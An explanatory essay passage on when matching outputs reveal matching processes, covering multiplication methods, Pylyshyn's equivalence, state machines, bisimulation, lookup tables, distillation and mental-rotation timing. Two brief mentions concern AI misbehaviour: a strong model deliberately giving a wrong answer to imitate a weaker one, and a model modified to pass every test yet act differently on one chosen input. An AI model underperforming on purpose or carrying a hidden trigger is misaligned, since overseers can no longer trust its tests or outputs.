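# Matching Outputs and Matching Processes: When the Way a Result Was Produced Matters

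## What does it mean for two systems to match in output but not in process?

Two systems are output-equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are process-equivalent when they also reach those outputs in the same way, at some stated level of detail. Systems can be output-equivalent without being process-equivalent, and this matters in several fields. A psychologist may want to know whether a program that behaves like a person also produces that behavior the way a person does. A court may examine an expert's method separately from the conclusion. An engineer, though, is often satisfied with correct results.

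Three clerks can multiply 23 by 17 using different processes and all get 391. The first has a printed table of products for every pair of whole numbers up to 25 and reads the answer where the row for 23 meets the column for 17. This is a lookup table, a stored list of inputs with their outputs, so the clerk only has to retrieve the answer. The second does long multiplication. Seven times 3 is 21, so the clerk writes 1 and carries 2; 7 times 2 is 14, and the carried 2 makes 16, so the first row is 161. The 1 in 17 stands for ten, so the second row is 230, and the rows add up to 391. The third writes down 23 and adds 23 to it sixteen times (46, 69, 92 and so on) to reach 391.

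| | Stored table | Long multiplication | Repeated addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to 23 × 17 | 391 | 391 | 391 |
| Work needed | One retrieval | Four single-digit products, a carry and the sum of two rows | Sixteen additions |
| A likely mistake | A misprint, say 319 | A forgotten carry, which gives 371 | A lost count, which gives 368 or 414 |
| Answer to 23 × 170 | None, because the table has no such entry | 3,910, after six single-digit products | 3,910, after 169 additions |

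The methods lead to different mistakes because they involve different steps. Someone who loses count while adding 23s ends up a multiple of 23 away from the right answer. The forgotten carry was worth two tens, so that answer is 20 too low. A misprint in a table may have no arithmetical relation to the true product, and it affects only one entry. The difference in effort also grows quickly with larger numbers. For 2,314 × 1,723, long multiplication takes sixteen single-digit products and repeated addition takes 1,722 additions, while a table of all pairs up to 9,999 would need almost 100 million entries.

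A *function* pairs inputs with outputs, regardless of how the outputs are computed. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure for computing a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* gives the school methods for addition, multiplication and division as examples. Many algorithms can compute the same function. Strictly speaking, the clerk with the table computes a function defined for fewer pairs of numbers than the other two clerks do, since that clerk cannot answer 23 × 170. A claim that systems match in output therefore needs to specify a range of inputs. All three clerks match when both numbers are 25 or less, but only two of them match beyond that range.

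*Provenance* is a wider notion than process. It covers a result's source, the method used to produce it and how it was handled along the way. The clerk only reads 391 from the table, but the provenance of the clerk's answer also includes the earlier work of other people who calculated the product, set it in type and perhaps corrected the proofs.

Suppose a programmer writes a program to imitate one particular pupil, mistakes included, so that it gives 371 whenever the pupil would. The program is a *simulation*, a system built or trained to reproduce another system's behaviour. It might work in columns and drop carries as the pupil does, or it might hold a list of the pupil's old answers. Either would count as a simulation. Some simulations also produce the real thing: simulating a multiplication yields an actual product, though simulating weather yields no rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia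 of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think computers could only mimic thought, just as they only mimic weather. That comparison needs an argument that thinking is like weather in this respect.

### Levels of description

In a 1982 book, the vision scientist David Marr separated three questions about any information-processing system: what it computes, what procedure it uses, and what material carries out that procedure. He called these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. The clerks agree at the computational level for small numbers but differ at the algorithmic level. Long multiplication on paper and in a silicon chip agrees at both levels and differs only in material.

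Real calculating machines can differ greatly in how they work. *Mind, Body, World* (Dawson, 2013) compares the Victor 1800, a desk calculator from 1971, with Charles Babbage's difference engine. The Victor has integrated circuits and works on binary numbers. Babbage's machine has a geared column for each decimal digit, and when the operator turns the crank, it first adds the odd-numbered columns to the even-numbered ones and then the even to the odd. Both are calculators because they produce the same sums from the same numbers.

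The material can also vary while the function stays the same, as in two telegraph relays that Dawson describes. The Page relay used an electromagnet. Thomas Edison's replacement used friction against a rotating chalk drum and fitted exactly in the Page relay's place. Operators got the same clicks, but the physics was so different that the same patent did not cover both.

Dawson puts a fourth level between procedure and material, and the long multiplication shows why he needs it. One of its steps was "seven times 3 is 21", which the clerk may have remembered or worked out by counting 7, 14, 21. If every step required a further procedure, the explanation would never end, so it has to stop at operations that the system performs without one. These basic operations, the objects they work on, and the scheme that decides which operation comes next make up the system's *functional architecture*.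 One can describe an architecture without saying what it is made of, much as a programming manual describes a language's commands without describing the computer.

### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the distinction its best-known form in a 1984 book, though Rosenberg and Mackintosh had already discussed it under similar names in *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation* (1974). Two systems are *weakly equivalent* (that is, output equivalent) if they compute the same function. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, which makes strong equivalence a very demanding form of process equivalence.

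Pylyshyn's test is demanding because the architecture has to match as well as the algorithm. Two pupils might both work out 23 × 17 in columns, one knowing the single-digit products by heart and the other counting them up each time. Their answers and columns would match, but they would fail the test because 7 × 3 is a basic operation for one and a small procedure for the other. The difference would probably show in their timing. Dawson notes that a device that took steadily longer over 9 × 1, 9 × 2 and 9 × 3 could be adding nines. The two systems don't have to be made of the same material, so a silicon chip could in principle be strongly equivalent to a person.

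In *Computation and cognition* (1980), Pylyshyn worried that modellers had too much freedom. If they can choose both the program and the architecture, which supplies the basic operations the program runs on, they can keep adjusting the two until the model fits any experimental result. He therefore wanted separate evidence for each. He also proposed a criterion for telling them apart, which he called cognitive impenetrability. By this criterion, a function belongs to the fixed architecture only if a person's goals, beliefs and knowledge cannot influence it. For example, if telling a pupil that speed matters more than accuracy changes how the pupil gets from 7 and 3 to 21, then that step is not basic for the pupil, however quick it looks.

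### Grades of process equivalence

The third clerk added 23s, which took sixteen additions. Another clerk might have added 17s, which takes twenty-two. Whether these count as the same process depends on the level of detail used to compare them. Both are repeated addition, but they differ line by line. The right level of detail depends on what the comparison is for.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, make a choice of this sort for comparisons between people and AI systems. They think weak equivalence asks too little, since it leaves out how either system got its results. They think Pylyshyn's standard asks too much. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain, and in their view it has no need to, because part of the value of having different kinds of intelligence lies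 in the different ways they work. So they rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard" equivalence and define a coarser grade between the two, which they call "strong". It compares systems on seven features of activity:

- *generative trial and revision*: making many attempts and reworking the ones that fail;
- *temporal extension*: coming back to the same material on later occasions and carrying earlier work forward;
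- *engagement with uncertainty*: noticing that a problem is badly posed, and holding off from an answer the evidence does not support;
- *feedback with the medium*: letting the proof, canvas or dataset change the course of the work;
- *value-laden framing*: judging which problems and which moves are worth pursuing;
- *social and dialogical accountability*: answering to others, whose objections can alter how one sees the problem;
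- *the formative dimension*: being changed by the work, so that the next problem gets a different approach.

Two systems are strongly equivalent in this sense to the extent that they share the seven features, and fully so if they share all of them, even if each system realizes them differently. Very different systems can therefore be partly equivalent. A honeybee swarm choosing a nest site sends out scouts, recruits for promising sites by dancing, reduces support for rival sites with stop signals, and commits only as evidence builds up. Richardson and colleagues see this as the same cycle of trial, resistance and revision that a mathematician goes through, although nobody supposes that the swarm and the mathematician run the same algorithm.

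They propose measuring the seven features with "process audits", which give people and machines the same task and score how each solver behaves on each feature while working through it. Conventional evaluation scores only the output. An auditor might set a problem that lacks the information needed for a single answer, phrase it as though it had one, and see whether the solver notices. Two solvers with identical answers could get different audit scores, and a solver with a worse answer could score higher than one with a better answer.

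A drawback of the coarser grade is that its seven features would barely separate the clerks' long multiplication from repeated addition, or either of them from the printed table. None of the clerks tries something, fails and revises, and none questions whether 23 × 17 was the right sum to do. The features suit open-ended work but are nearly useless for telling one fixed routine from another, which is where Pylyshyn's standard is informative. The choice of features also assumes that intelligence consists in this kind of activity, and a reader who rejects that thesis has less reason to accept the list. Richardson and colleagues conjecture that optimizing outputs alone may bring a system close to human-level general intelligence without achieving it, and they offer this conjecture for audits to test.

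"Strong equivalence" now has two meanings in this literature. Pylyshyn uses it to mean the same algorithm on the same architecture, while Richardson and colleagues use it to mean a shared set of seven features. A system could satisfy the newer definition and fail the older one. "Process equivalence" can also mislead, since Rmus and colleagues (2026) use it for behaviour that is indistinguishable by statistical measures of how people and machines perform a task. Stating the level of detail at which two systems are said to match avoids the ambiguity in both terms.

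### Where equal outputs are enough

Some people want only weak equivalence, for good reasons. Two cryptography standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (FIPS 186-5, on digital signatures, and SP 800-90A Rev. 1, on generating random bits) define two processes as equivalent if the same input values lead to the same output. The signature standard counts as input any value that becomes available while the process is running. Equivalence in this sense doesn't depend on algorithm, architecture, material or speed, so long multiplication and repeated addition would count as equivalent wherever both finish. This makes sense for a standard whose users must be able to work with one another's results, because a programmer can compute the required value by a faster method without breaking anything for the person who receives it.

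The philosopher Ned Block makes a similar point about medicine in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. He says that anyone who wants to know whether a machine is good at diagnosing pneumonia should look at how well it diagnoses pneumonia, and that it doesn't matter whether the machine does this as a person would. This concession carries more weight because Block rejects the idea that behaviour settles what a mind is. Whether the process matters depends on the purpose, since somebody studying how doctors reason would need to know much more about the machine than its success rate.

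### Three jobs for an output

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a pupil has learned long multiplication, but has only a sheet of paper with the number 391 on it. The number is poor evidence of how the pupil got it, because a pupil who looked up the answer in a printed table would have written the same thing.

A warehouse manager has 23 crates of 17 bottles and wants to know how many bottles that makes. The manager needs a reason to believe the answer, 391. One reason could be that the source is reliable, meaning that it gets a high share of calculations like this one right. The manager could also divide 391 by 17 and get 23, in which case the source's reliability no longer matters. The printed table that was useless to the teacher would work well for the manager.

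A customs officer needs the same number, but the law requires the importer to declare it. Even if the officer has already counted the bottles and is sure there are 391, an unsigned sheet is not a declaration. The officer needs a figure from someone who is entitled to give it and must answer for it. The importer's signature would not change the number, but it would let the officer clear the shipment.

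## Can matching outputs show that two systems work the same way?

The teacher who has only the number 391 could ask the pupil for more answers. Suppose the pupil gets 500 products right, and so does a classmate who is known to use long multiplication. It is tempting to conclude that the two children multiply in the same way. The argument against drawing that conclusion is short:

1. A function has many algorithms.
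2. A finite test samples only part of a function.
3. By step 2, two systems that match on the test may still differ on inputs outside it.
4. By step 1, they may also have produced the matching answers in different ways.
5. So a match does not by itself show that two systems work the same way.

Step 1 is hardly controversial. Dawson points out that descriptions of the known methods for sorting a list fill hundreds of pages, and that infinitely many algorithms could in principle compute any given function. Most of these are uninteresting, since anyone can make a new algorithm by adding 1 and then subtracting it. But the clerks' methods differ in more than redundant steps like these.

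The doubts in steps 3 and 4 are separate. Even if the teacher tested all 625 products up to 25 × 25, the pupil might be reading the answers from a printed table. And a teacher who watched the pupil work out 23 × 17 in columns would see how the pupil got that answer, but still wouldn't know whether the pupil can manage 23 × 170.

Random testing reduces the doubt about untested inputs. A pupil who gets 1 percent of products wrong has about 1 chance in 23,000 of answering 1,000 randomly chosen problems without a mistake. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that mistakes are rare, if later problems come from the same pool, but it is weak evidence about any particular problem. Glukhov (2026) raises this worry about trained AI models in *Position*, because someone could modify a model so that it passes every test but behaves differently on one chosen input. In Glukhov's view, testing can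 refute the claim that two models compute the same function but cannot establish it.

### Experiments on a closed box

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore proved a version of step 3 for finite-state machines. Such a machine has a limited number of internal states, and its current state and the input together determine what it does next, so the same button can have different effects at different times. Moore imagined an experimenter who can press the buttons and read the outputs but cannot open the box. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes his result that, for any machine and any experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results, even though some further experiment would distinguish them from the original.

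Fields explains that experiments can put a lower bound on the number of states a system has, but never an upper bound. Suppose an experimenter presses the button on a box 1,000 times and its display shows 0 each time. The box could have a single state and always show 0, or it could have 1,001 states, move to a new one at each press, and show a 1 on press 1,001. One more press would distinguish the two, but if it also showed 0, a box with 1,002 states could still fit the results.

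But if the experimenter knows that the box has at most 1,000 states, perhaps because the manufacturer guarantees it, then seeing only zeros over 1,000 presses proves that the box will always show zeros. Counting the state it started in, the box has gone through a sequence of 1,001 states, so at least one state must have occurred twice. With only one button, the box does the same thing each time it returns to a state, so it will keep repeating a sequence that has produced only zeros.

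Machines with more buttons need a longer test, but a finite one is still enough. In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis describe a *checking sequence*, a series of inputs that exposes any machine that differs from the specification, provided the machine has no more states than the specification. For each combination of state and input, the tester puts the box in that state, applies the input, checks the output, and then applies further inputs to identify the resulting state. If the box has a reliable reset button, the length of the sequence grows with the number of inputs times the cube of the number of states. A box with ten inputs and 100 states would take roughly 10 million steps to test.

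If the specification has no redundant states, as Lee and Yannakakis assume, a box that passes this test has the same diagram of states and transitions as the specification, apart from the names of the states. At that level of detail, the outputs do show how the box works, but only because the tester already knew how many states the box could have. No series of outputs could have established that limit. The diagram also does not show how the box gets from one state to the next. A circuit might compute each transition, or a stored list might hold them all.

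The bound must also be small to be useful. A device with only 1,000 bits of memory can be in about 10^301 states, which is too many for a checking sequence to be practical. Without a bound, no algorithm can work out the diagram of every machine, although the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* adds that a great part of these machines can be deciphered.

### A machine that has already chosen

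Systems can also differ in when they make a choice. Noll and Thiemann (2025), in *Concurrency Theory*, a university course, use two vending machines that sell coffee and tea. The open machine takes a coin and then lets the buyer press either button. The committed machine settles on coffee or tea as the coin drops, and afterwards only that button works. Each starts again once it has served a drink. In the notation of the field, where a dot means "and then" and a plus sign means a choice, one round looks like this:

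- open machine: coin.(coffee + tea)
- committed machine: coin.coffee + coin.tea

A *trace* is a sequence of actions that a system can go through. Both machines can go through "coin, coffee" and "coin, tea", and both can repeat these rounds in any order. They have the same traces, so they are *trace equivalent*. Yet someone who wants tea always gets it from the open machine, whereas the committed machine may take the coin and offer only coffee. Noll and Thiemann consider the main problem with trace equivalence to be that two systems can have the same traces even though only one of them can leave its user stuck.

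*Bisimulation*, a stricter standard associated with the computer scientist Robin Milner, distinguishes the two vending machines. Two systems are bisimilar if their states can be paired so that whenever either system takes a step, the other can take the same kind of step, and the resulting states are also paired. When both machines are waiting for a coin, the committed machine can take one and move to its coffee-only state. The open machine can also take a coin, but it moves to a state where both buttons work. These two new states cannot be paired, because the open machine can now serve tea and the committed machine cannot. Trace equivalence and bisimulation coincide for systems that never have two different ways to take the same step, but the committed machine does, since a coin can lead it to either of two states.

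*Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) disputes the reading that Milner's machines match in everything observable and still differ. It argues that an observer misses the difference only because the definitions treat the machines as black boxes that report only whether a sequence is allowed. The objection seems right as far as it goes. A buyer who presses "tea" and gets nothing has observed something, and could tell the machines apart after enough attempts. A log of completed sales would not record that failure, so anyone who claims that two systems match should say what counts as an output as well as which inputs the claim covers.

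Even bisimilar systems can work differently. Noll and Thiemann show that a system with infinitely many states, each leading to the next by the same action, is bisimilar to a one-state system that repeats the action. A turnstile that keeps an endless internal count of visitors but never uses it would therefore be bisimilar to one that does not count. Angius and Primiero's *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts* defines an exact copy of a computational artefact by bisimulation, but applies the definition to specifications, because the same specification can be implemented in many programming languages and on many architectures.

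### A conversation from a table

Block took step 4 to its extreme in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of fixed length, say an hour. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. It would converse sensibly for the full hour. Block thought that it nevertheless had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence it showed was the programmers'.

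He argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to any input. He held that it also depends on how a system produces the replies, a doctrine he called psychologism. The table covers every input that could come up within the hour, so his argument doesn't rely on untested inputs.

The table would be very large even if the judge could only say yes or no. There would be two possible histories after one turn, four after two, and 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, after 100. The table also needs a row for every earlier point in the conversation, which brings the total to about 2.5 × 10^30 rows. At one carbon atom per row, it would weigh about 50 tonnes. If the judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn, there would be 10^81 histories after 27 turns, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

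Some people therefore dismiss the example. No such table can exist, so any real system that keeps up a long, open conversation must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block anticipated this objection. His claim was about what the word "intelligence" means, and a machine that is merely conceivable is enough to support a claim of that kind. But the objection is a good one if the question is what a real system's answers are evidence of, because a system that answers new questions from a range far too large to store must have some way of generating answers.

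Ruling out a printed table still leaves many methods the system could be using. Long multiplication and repeated addition, for example, both fit on a sheet of instructions, and both cover products that no printed table could hold. Real systems can also mix storage with computation. A pupil may remember the products that come up in every textbook and work out the rest, in which case a test made up of textbook problems would check only the pupil's memory.

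### Simulated storms and unfolded networks

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle objected to another inference, that a computer simulation of a mind would understand things. He wrote that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched, and he saw no more reason to expect understanding from a simulated mind. But some things do survive simulation, since a computer that simulates multiplication really multiplies, and the dispute is over whether understanding is one of them.

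Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish several relations that the word "simulation" can refer to. In an *external simulation*, an observer interprets one system's states as standing for another's. A climate model simulates a storm in this sense, because people read certain numbers as air pressure or wind speed. A system *implements* a computation if its physical states change in the pattern the computation requires across the whole range of inputs, not just in one recorded run. It *intrinsically realizes* the computation if the states in that pattern also make a causal difference within the system and are not groupings that an observer has imposed.

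A computer can perform a calculation by implementing the right pattern of states, but it can't produce a storm that way, because a storm needs moving air and water. Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends only on a system's causal and computational organization, then a simulation that realizes that organization is conscious. They don't claim that current computers realize it, but they do claim that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must say which structure it lacks, and that calling it "only a simulation" doesn't do this.

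Searle's objection concerns what a matching process would establish, which is a separate question from whether matching outputs reveal one. He would deny understanding even to a computer that followed the same program as a person's mind. Two forecasting programs might predict the same rainfall by different methods, one by solving equations for the movement of air and the other by averaging past years, though neither would produce rain.

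The *unfolding argument* is closer to that question. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues published it in 2019 against theories that make consciousness depend on feedback, in particular integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way a system's parts affect one another. In a network with feedback, signals can return to parts they have already passed through, while in a feed-forward network they travel in only one direction. For any network with feedback and any fixed number of time steps, one can build a feed-forward twin with the same outputs by copying the network once for each step and having each copy pass its result to the next.

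Consider a unit that outputs whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. It stores one value, which starts at "even" and flips whenever a 1 arrives. Given 1, 0, 1, the value changes to "odd", stays "odd", then changes back to "even". Its unfolded twin for three inputs has three units in a row, each receiving one input. Given the same sequence, the first unit flips "even" to "odd", the second passes "odd" along, and the third flips it and outputs "even". The two systems give the same answer for all eight possible sequences of three inputs, but the twin has no unit for a fourth input, so the match again holds only over a stated range.

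A person's report of an experience is also an output. An unfolded version of the person's brain would give the same reports, so Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment based on reports could show that feedback matters. They conclude that the theories are either false or outside science.

Kanai and Ma accept the construction but respond differently. Their earlier theory treated two systems as equivalent if they had the same complete input-output behaviour, so it did not distinguish between a feedback network, its unfolded twin and a sufficiently large lookup table. They now regard this as a shortcoming for a theory of consciousness, and they add interventions (deliberate changes to a system's internal state) and readings taken inside the system. The odd-or-even units show how this could help. Cutting the input wire of the unit with feedback stops it from registering any input, while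 cutting the input wire of the second unit in the twin affects only the second input. The unfolding argument is therefore strong against anyone who allows only outputs as evidence, but much weaker against someone who can examine and alter the system's internals.

### Turing's criterion

Alan Turing made the classic case for judging by performance in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Nobody can inspect another person's thinking directly, so people go by what others say and do. Turing remarked that they usually adopt the polite convention that everyone thinks, and he saw no good reason to hold a machine to a stricter standard. He also expected questioning to be a demanding test, since a judge can follow up on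 an answer. In one of his examples, an examiner asks a sonnet writer why one word would not do as well as another.

None of this conflicts with the five steps, because Turing didn't claim that a successful machine would work as a person does. He considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this a strong objection, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game satisfactorily. He offered output equivalence as a reason to credit a machine with thinking, and left process equivalence aside.

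The polite convention rests on people's similar brains and childhoods as well as on their conversation. These similarities give us some reason to expect similar processes when two people behave alike. We can't assume them for a machine of unknown design, so the same behaviour supports a weaker conclusion about its process.

### Mutual reduction

Another reply is that the question itself is confused. The online essay *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* criticizes remarks such as "it isn't writing poetry, it's just predicting words". One task *reduces* to another if anyone with a machine for the second could use it to do the first with little extra work. According to the essay, if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which one a machine is "really" doing.

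Multiplying and squaring are a pair of this kind. Anyone who can multiply can square a number by multiplying it by itself. A clerk who has only a table of squares can also multiply two numbers, by looking up the square of their sum, subtracting the square of their difference, and dividing by 4. For 23 × 17, the sum is 40 and the difference is 6, so the clerk subtracts 36 from 1,600 to get 1,564, then divides by 4 to get 391. The clerk is really multiplying, even though the method relies on looking up squares.

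This shows something about tasks but not about processes. The definition of reduction covers every machine that can do the task, whatever its method, so it doesn't distinguish between methods. But the clerk still got 391 by a particular method, and that method affects which mistakes a misprint would cause. A misprint in the square of 40 would spoil 23 × 17, 22 × 18 and 21 × 19, while a misprint in a table of products would spoil only one entry. The essay is persuasive against someone who says "just" and has no further difference in mind, but its argument doesn't apply to someone who wants to know which mistakes to expect.

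Readers of the essay also objected that exact reductions are rare, and that where two tasks only roughly reduce to each other, the two descriptions lead to different predictions in unusual cases. One reader gave the example of the Godot game engine, which reproduces the general look of a lit scene with shortcuts that don't follow the physics of light. Someone who thinks of it as a simulator of light will make bad predictions about a scene full of strange reflective and translucent materials. Someone replied that every such description has limits, since a desktop computer doesn't multiply matrices inside the sun's corona either. That is true, but people do use game engines for scenes with glass and mirrors, and someone who knows the engine's shortcuts can guess in advance where it will go wrong.

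### When one AI model imitates another

Developers often train one AI model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. Gudibande and colleagues ran a well-known early test of this method in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters (small by today's standards) on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students had closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks well covered by their training examples. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style more than its knowledge. This is an example of step 3, because the raters had sampled a part of the function on which the two systems looked alike.

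That result does not hold for all later models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained worked reasoning and a final answer. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale trial and error instead of on a teacher model's examples. Imitation can therefore pass on real competence, at least when the examples include the reasoning.

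Training a student model on a teacher's outputs may not make it work the way the teacher does. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li and colleagues trained a model on 17,000 long worked solutions and then altered the examples. Training on solutions with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percent, while shuffling or deleting steps did much more damage. The student seems to have learned how to lay out an attempt, check it and start again, and a model could use much of this even if its internal computation were quite unlike the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can also pick up traits that no reader could find in the training data.

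Comparing the two models' internal numbers one by one would not show whether they work the same way. Glukhov notes that the units within a layer of a neural network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the output. A layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million such arrangements. Nobody would call these different methods, so a useful comparison requires deciding which internal differences count.

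A match between student and teacher is also weaker evidence of a shared process than the same match between two systems built independently. The developer adjusted the student until its answers resembled the teacher's, so some resemblance was to be expected whatever process the student used. If two independent systems agreed just as closely, especially if they made the same odd mistakes, their agreement would need another explanation, which could be a shared process or shared training data.

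Prompting can produce matching outputs without any training. Suppose a user asks a strong model to answer arithmetic problems as a much weaker model would. The weaker model might write 371 for 23 × 17 because it dropped a carry, without ever having computed the right answer, 391. The strong model could write 371 by first computing 391 and then choosing a likely mistake.

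## What evidence tells one process from another?

The answer 371 looks the same whether the model's mistake was real or deliberate. To find out which it was, an investigator can look at three other kinds of evidence. The first is the pattern of response times and mistakes over many problems. The second comes from inside the system, where the investigator can record or change something and watch the output. The third is the system's own account of its work, such as the steps a pupil writes out.

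### Timing and errors

We could tell the clerks apart by timing them, without seeing their desks. Adding 23s takes longer as the other number grows, while reading the printed table takes about the same time for any product.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing was of an armlike object made of ten cubes, with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the objects had the same shape, usually in different orientations. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so subjects could not decide by spotting a feature that only one object had. Subjects pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", as quickly as they could while keeping mistakes to a minimum.

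For the "same" pairs, response time rose linearly with the angle between the two objects. Subjects took about 1 second when the orientations matched and between 4 and 6 seconds when they differed by 180 degrees. Shepard and Metzler estimated the average rate of mental rotation at roughly 60 degrees per second. Only 3.2 percent of responses were wrong.

Some pairs of drawings differed by a rotation of the picture on the page, and others by a rotation of the object in depth, which changes the drawing in a more complicated way. Subjects were no slower on the second kind. If they had been comparing the flat drawings, the second kind should have been harder, so they seem to have been comparing solid objects in their minds. Afterwards all of them said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, though Shepard and Metzler warned that such reports need cautious interpretation.

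The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* describes two of the other explanations psychologists have proposed for the same straight line. People might compare the objects part by part instead of rotating a whole image. Or, as Just and Carpenter suggested after tracking eye movements, they might look back and forth more often when the angle between the drawings is larger. But eye movements between two pictures can't explain the results of an experiment Cooper and Shepard published in 1973, in which people saw a single tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or reversed. Response times still grew with the tilt, although less neatly. Later experimenters also found the effect in people blind from birth, who presumably rotate something they have felt rather than seen.

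These experiments made the eye-movement explanation unlikely, but they did not establish what the basic operations are. Funt (1983) argued that the straight line follows from the constraints of parallel processing, in which many simple units work at once. If so, someone could accept all of Shepard and Metzler's measurements and still disagree with them about what the mind does in each second.

Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* gives a general reason for this difficulty. An algorithm has a number of steps but no speed, since speed depends on the physical system that runs it. Suppose that, according to one theory, people solve problem A in 8 steps and problem B in 14, while according to a rival theory they solve A in 14 and B in 8. If people take longer over B, the first theory looks better, but the rival could still be right if its 8 steps for B were slow. Buller concludes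 that timing can decide between such theories only if each kind of computational step always corresponds to the same kind of brain process, and that research on computation and research on the brain therefore have to go together.

Timing is still useful evidence despite this condition. If the steps took arbitrary amounts of time, it would be a strange coincidence for all eight of Shepard and Metzler's subjects to produce straight lines. Timing can also rule out a theory that people expected to be true. Buller describes a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits, waited two seconds, and then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. Answers took longer for longer lists, which suggests that people scanned the list in memory. The efficient method would be to stop on finding the digit, which would make answers faster for digits near the start of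 the list. Those answers were no faster, so Sternberg's subjects apparently went through the whole list every time.

Errors have a different limitation. They are outputs, so two systems that match in every output also make the same errors. Buller points out that errors therefore can't be used to choose between theories that already reproduce every answer a person would give. In practice, few models match anyone that closely, and errors are still useful for ruling out methods. A pupil whose wrong answers to 23 × 17 are 368 and 414 has probably lost count while adding 23s. Richardson and colleagues note that measures of how people work through a task can also distinguish them from AI agents.

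### What an experiment on the inside can establish

An investigator who can examine a system's internal workings still has to decide what to record and how many trials to run. The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out when such an experiment can settle a claim about mechanism, such as the claim that no more than three components of a network are needed to carry its answer. To *certify* a claim is to assert it using a procedure whose risk of asserting it falsely stays below a chosen limit, whatever the true mechanism is.

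Whether experiments can certify a claim about a process depends on the claim's closest rival: of all the mechanisms that would make the claim false, the one whose experimental results are most like the real system's. If their results would be identical, no number of trials can certify the claim. If their results differ even slightly on average, each trial adds a little evidence against the rival, and enough trials will settle the matter.

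He and colleagues call the average evidence per trial *D\**, assuming that the experimenter divides the trials among the available measurements in the best way. They write α for the acceptable risk of a false claim. A procedure that is sure to certify a true claim needs at least log(1/α)/*D\** trials on average, where log is the natural logarithm. The formula gives these minimum costs:

| Evidence per trial (*D\**) | Trials at 5 percent risk | Trials at 0.1 percent risk |
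|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 691 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Cutting the risk to a fiftieth takes only 2.3 times as many trials. When each trial provides only weak evidence, however, the experimenter needs a large number of them. In the last row, more data of the same kind does not help, so the experimenter has to measure something else.

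He and colleagues built a pair of small systems that fall in the last row. The first is a feed-forward chain of three units, in which the first unit passes a 0 or 1 to the second, and the second passes it to the third. Each copy is right 69.7 percent of the time, so the third unit agrees with the first about 58 percent of the time, either because both copies were right or because two errors cancelled out. The second system is a network of four units with feedback. Each unit reads the other three and, with some noise, signals whether an odd number of them are on. The input bit reaches the output through all three other units, while the other starting bits each arrive twice and cancel. He and colleagues chose the noise levels so that after two updates this output also agrees with the input about 58 percent of the time.

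The two systems differ in *integrated information*, a measure of how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. The network with feedback has 0.28 bits of it and the chain has none. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output two updates later could not tell the systems apart even after a billion trials, so the unfolding argument holds exactly for this pair. But the second unit holds a copy of the input after one update in the chain, while in the network it holds a combination of three bits. Recording that unit, even with a sensor that is wrong 10 percent of the time, gives expected odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

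Recordings can't always distinguish one process from another when some units are hidden. Suppose a signal passes through two hidden units, and the recordings reveal only the product of how faithfully each one transmits it. A product of 0.32 could come from 0.8 and 0.4 or from 0.64 and 0.5, and longer recordings of the visible units would not show which. Intervening to set one of the hidden units separates the two cases, because the signal then no longer depends on both.

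A claim can also be hard to certify because of the quantity it is about. Integrated information, for example, jumps at certain points. In one network it is 1.13 bits when four units are equally reliable, but an arbitrarily small drop in one unit's reliability reduces it to 0.33 bits. Near such a jump, even a claim that is true by a wide margin can take a great deal of evidence to certify, because the claim is false of a rival that is almost identical. Halving the distance to the jump quadruples the evidence needed.

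### Equal accuracy, different circuits

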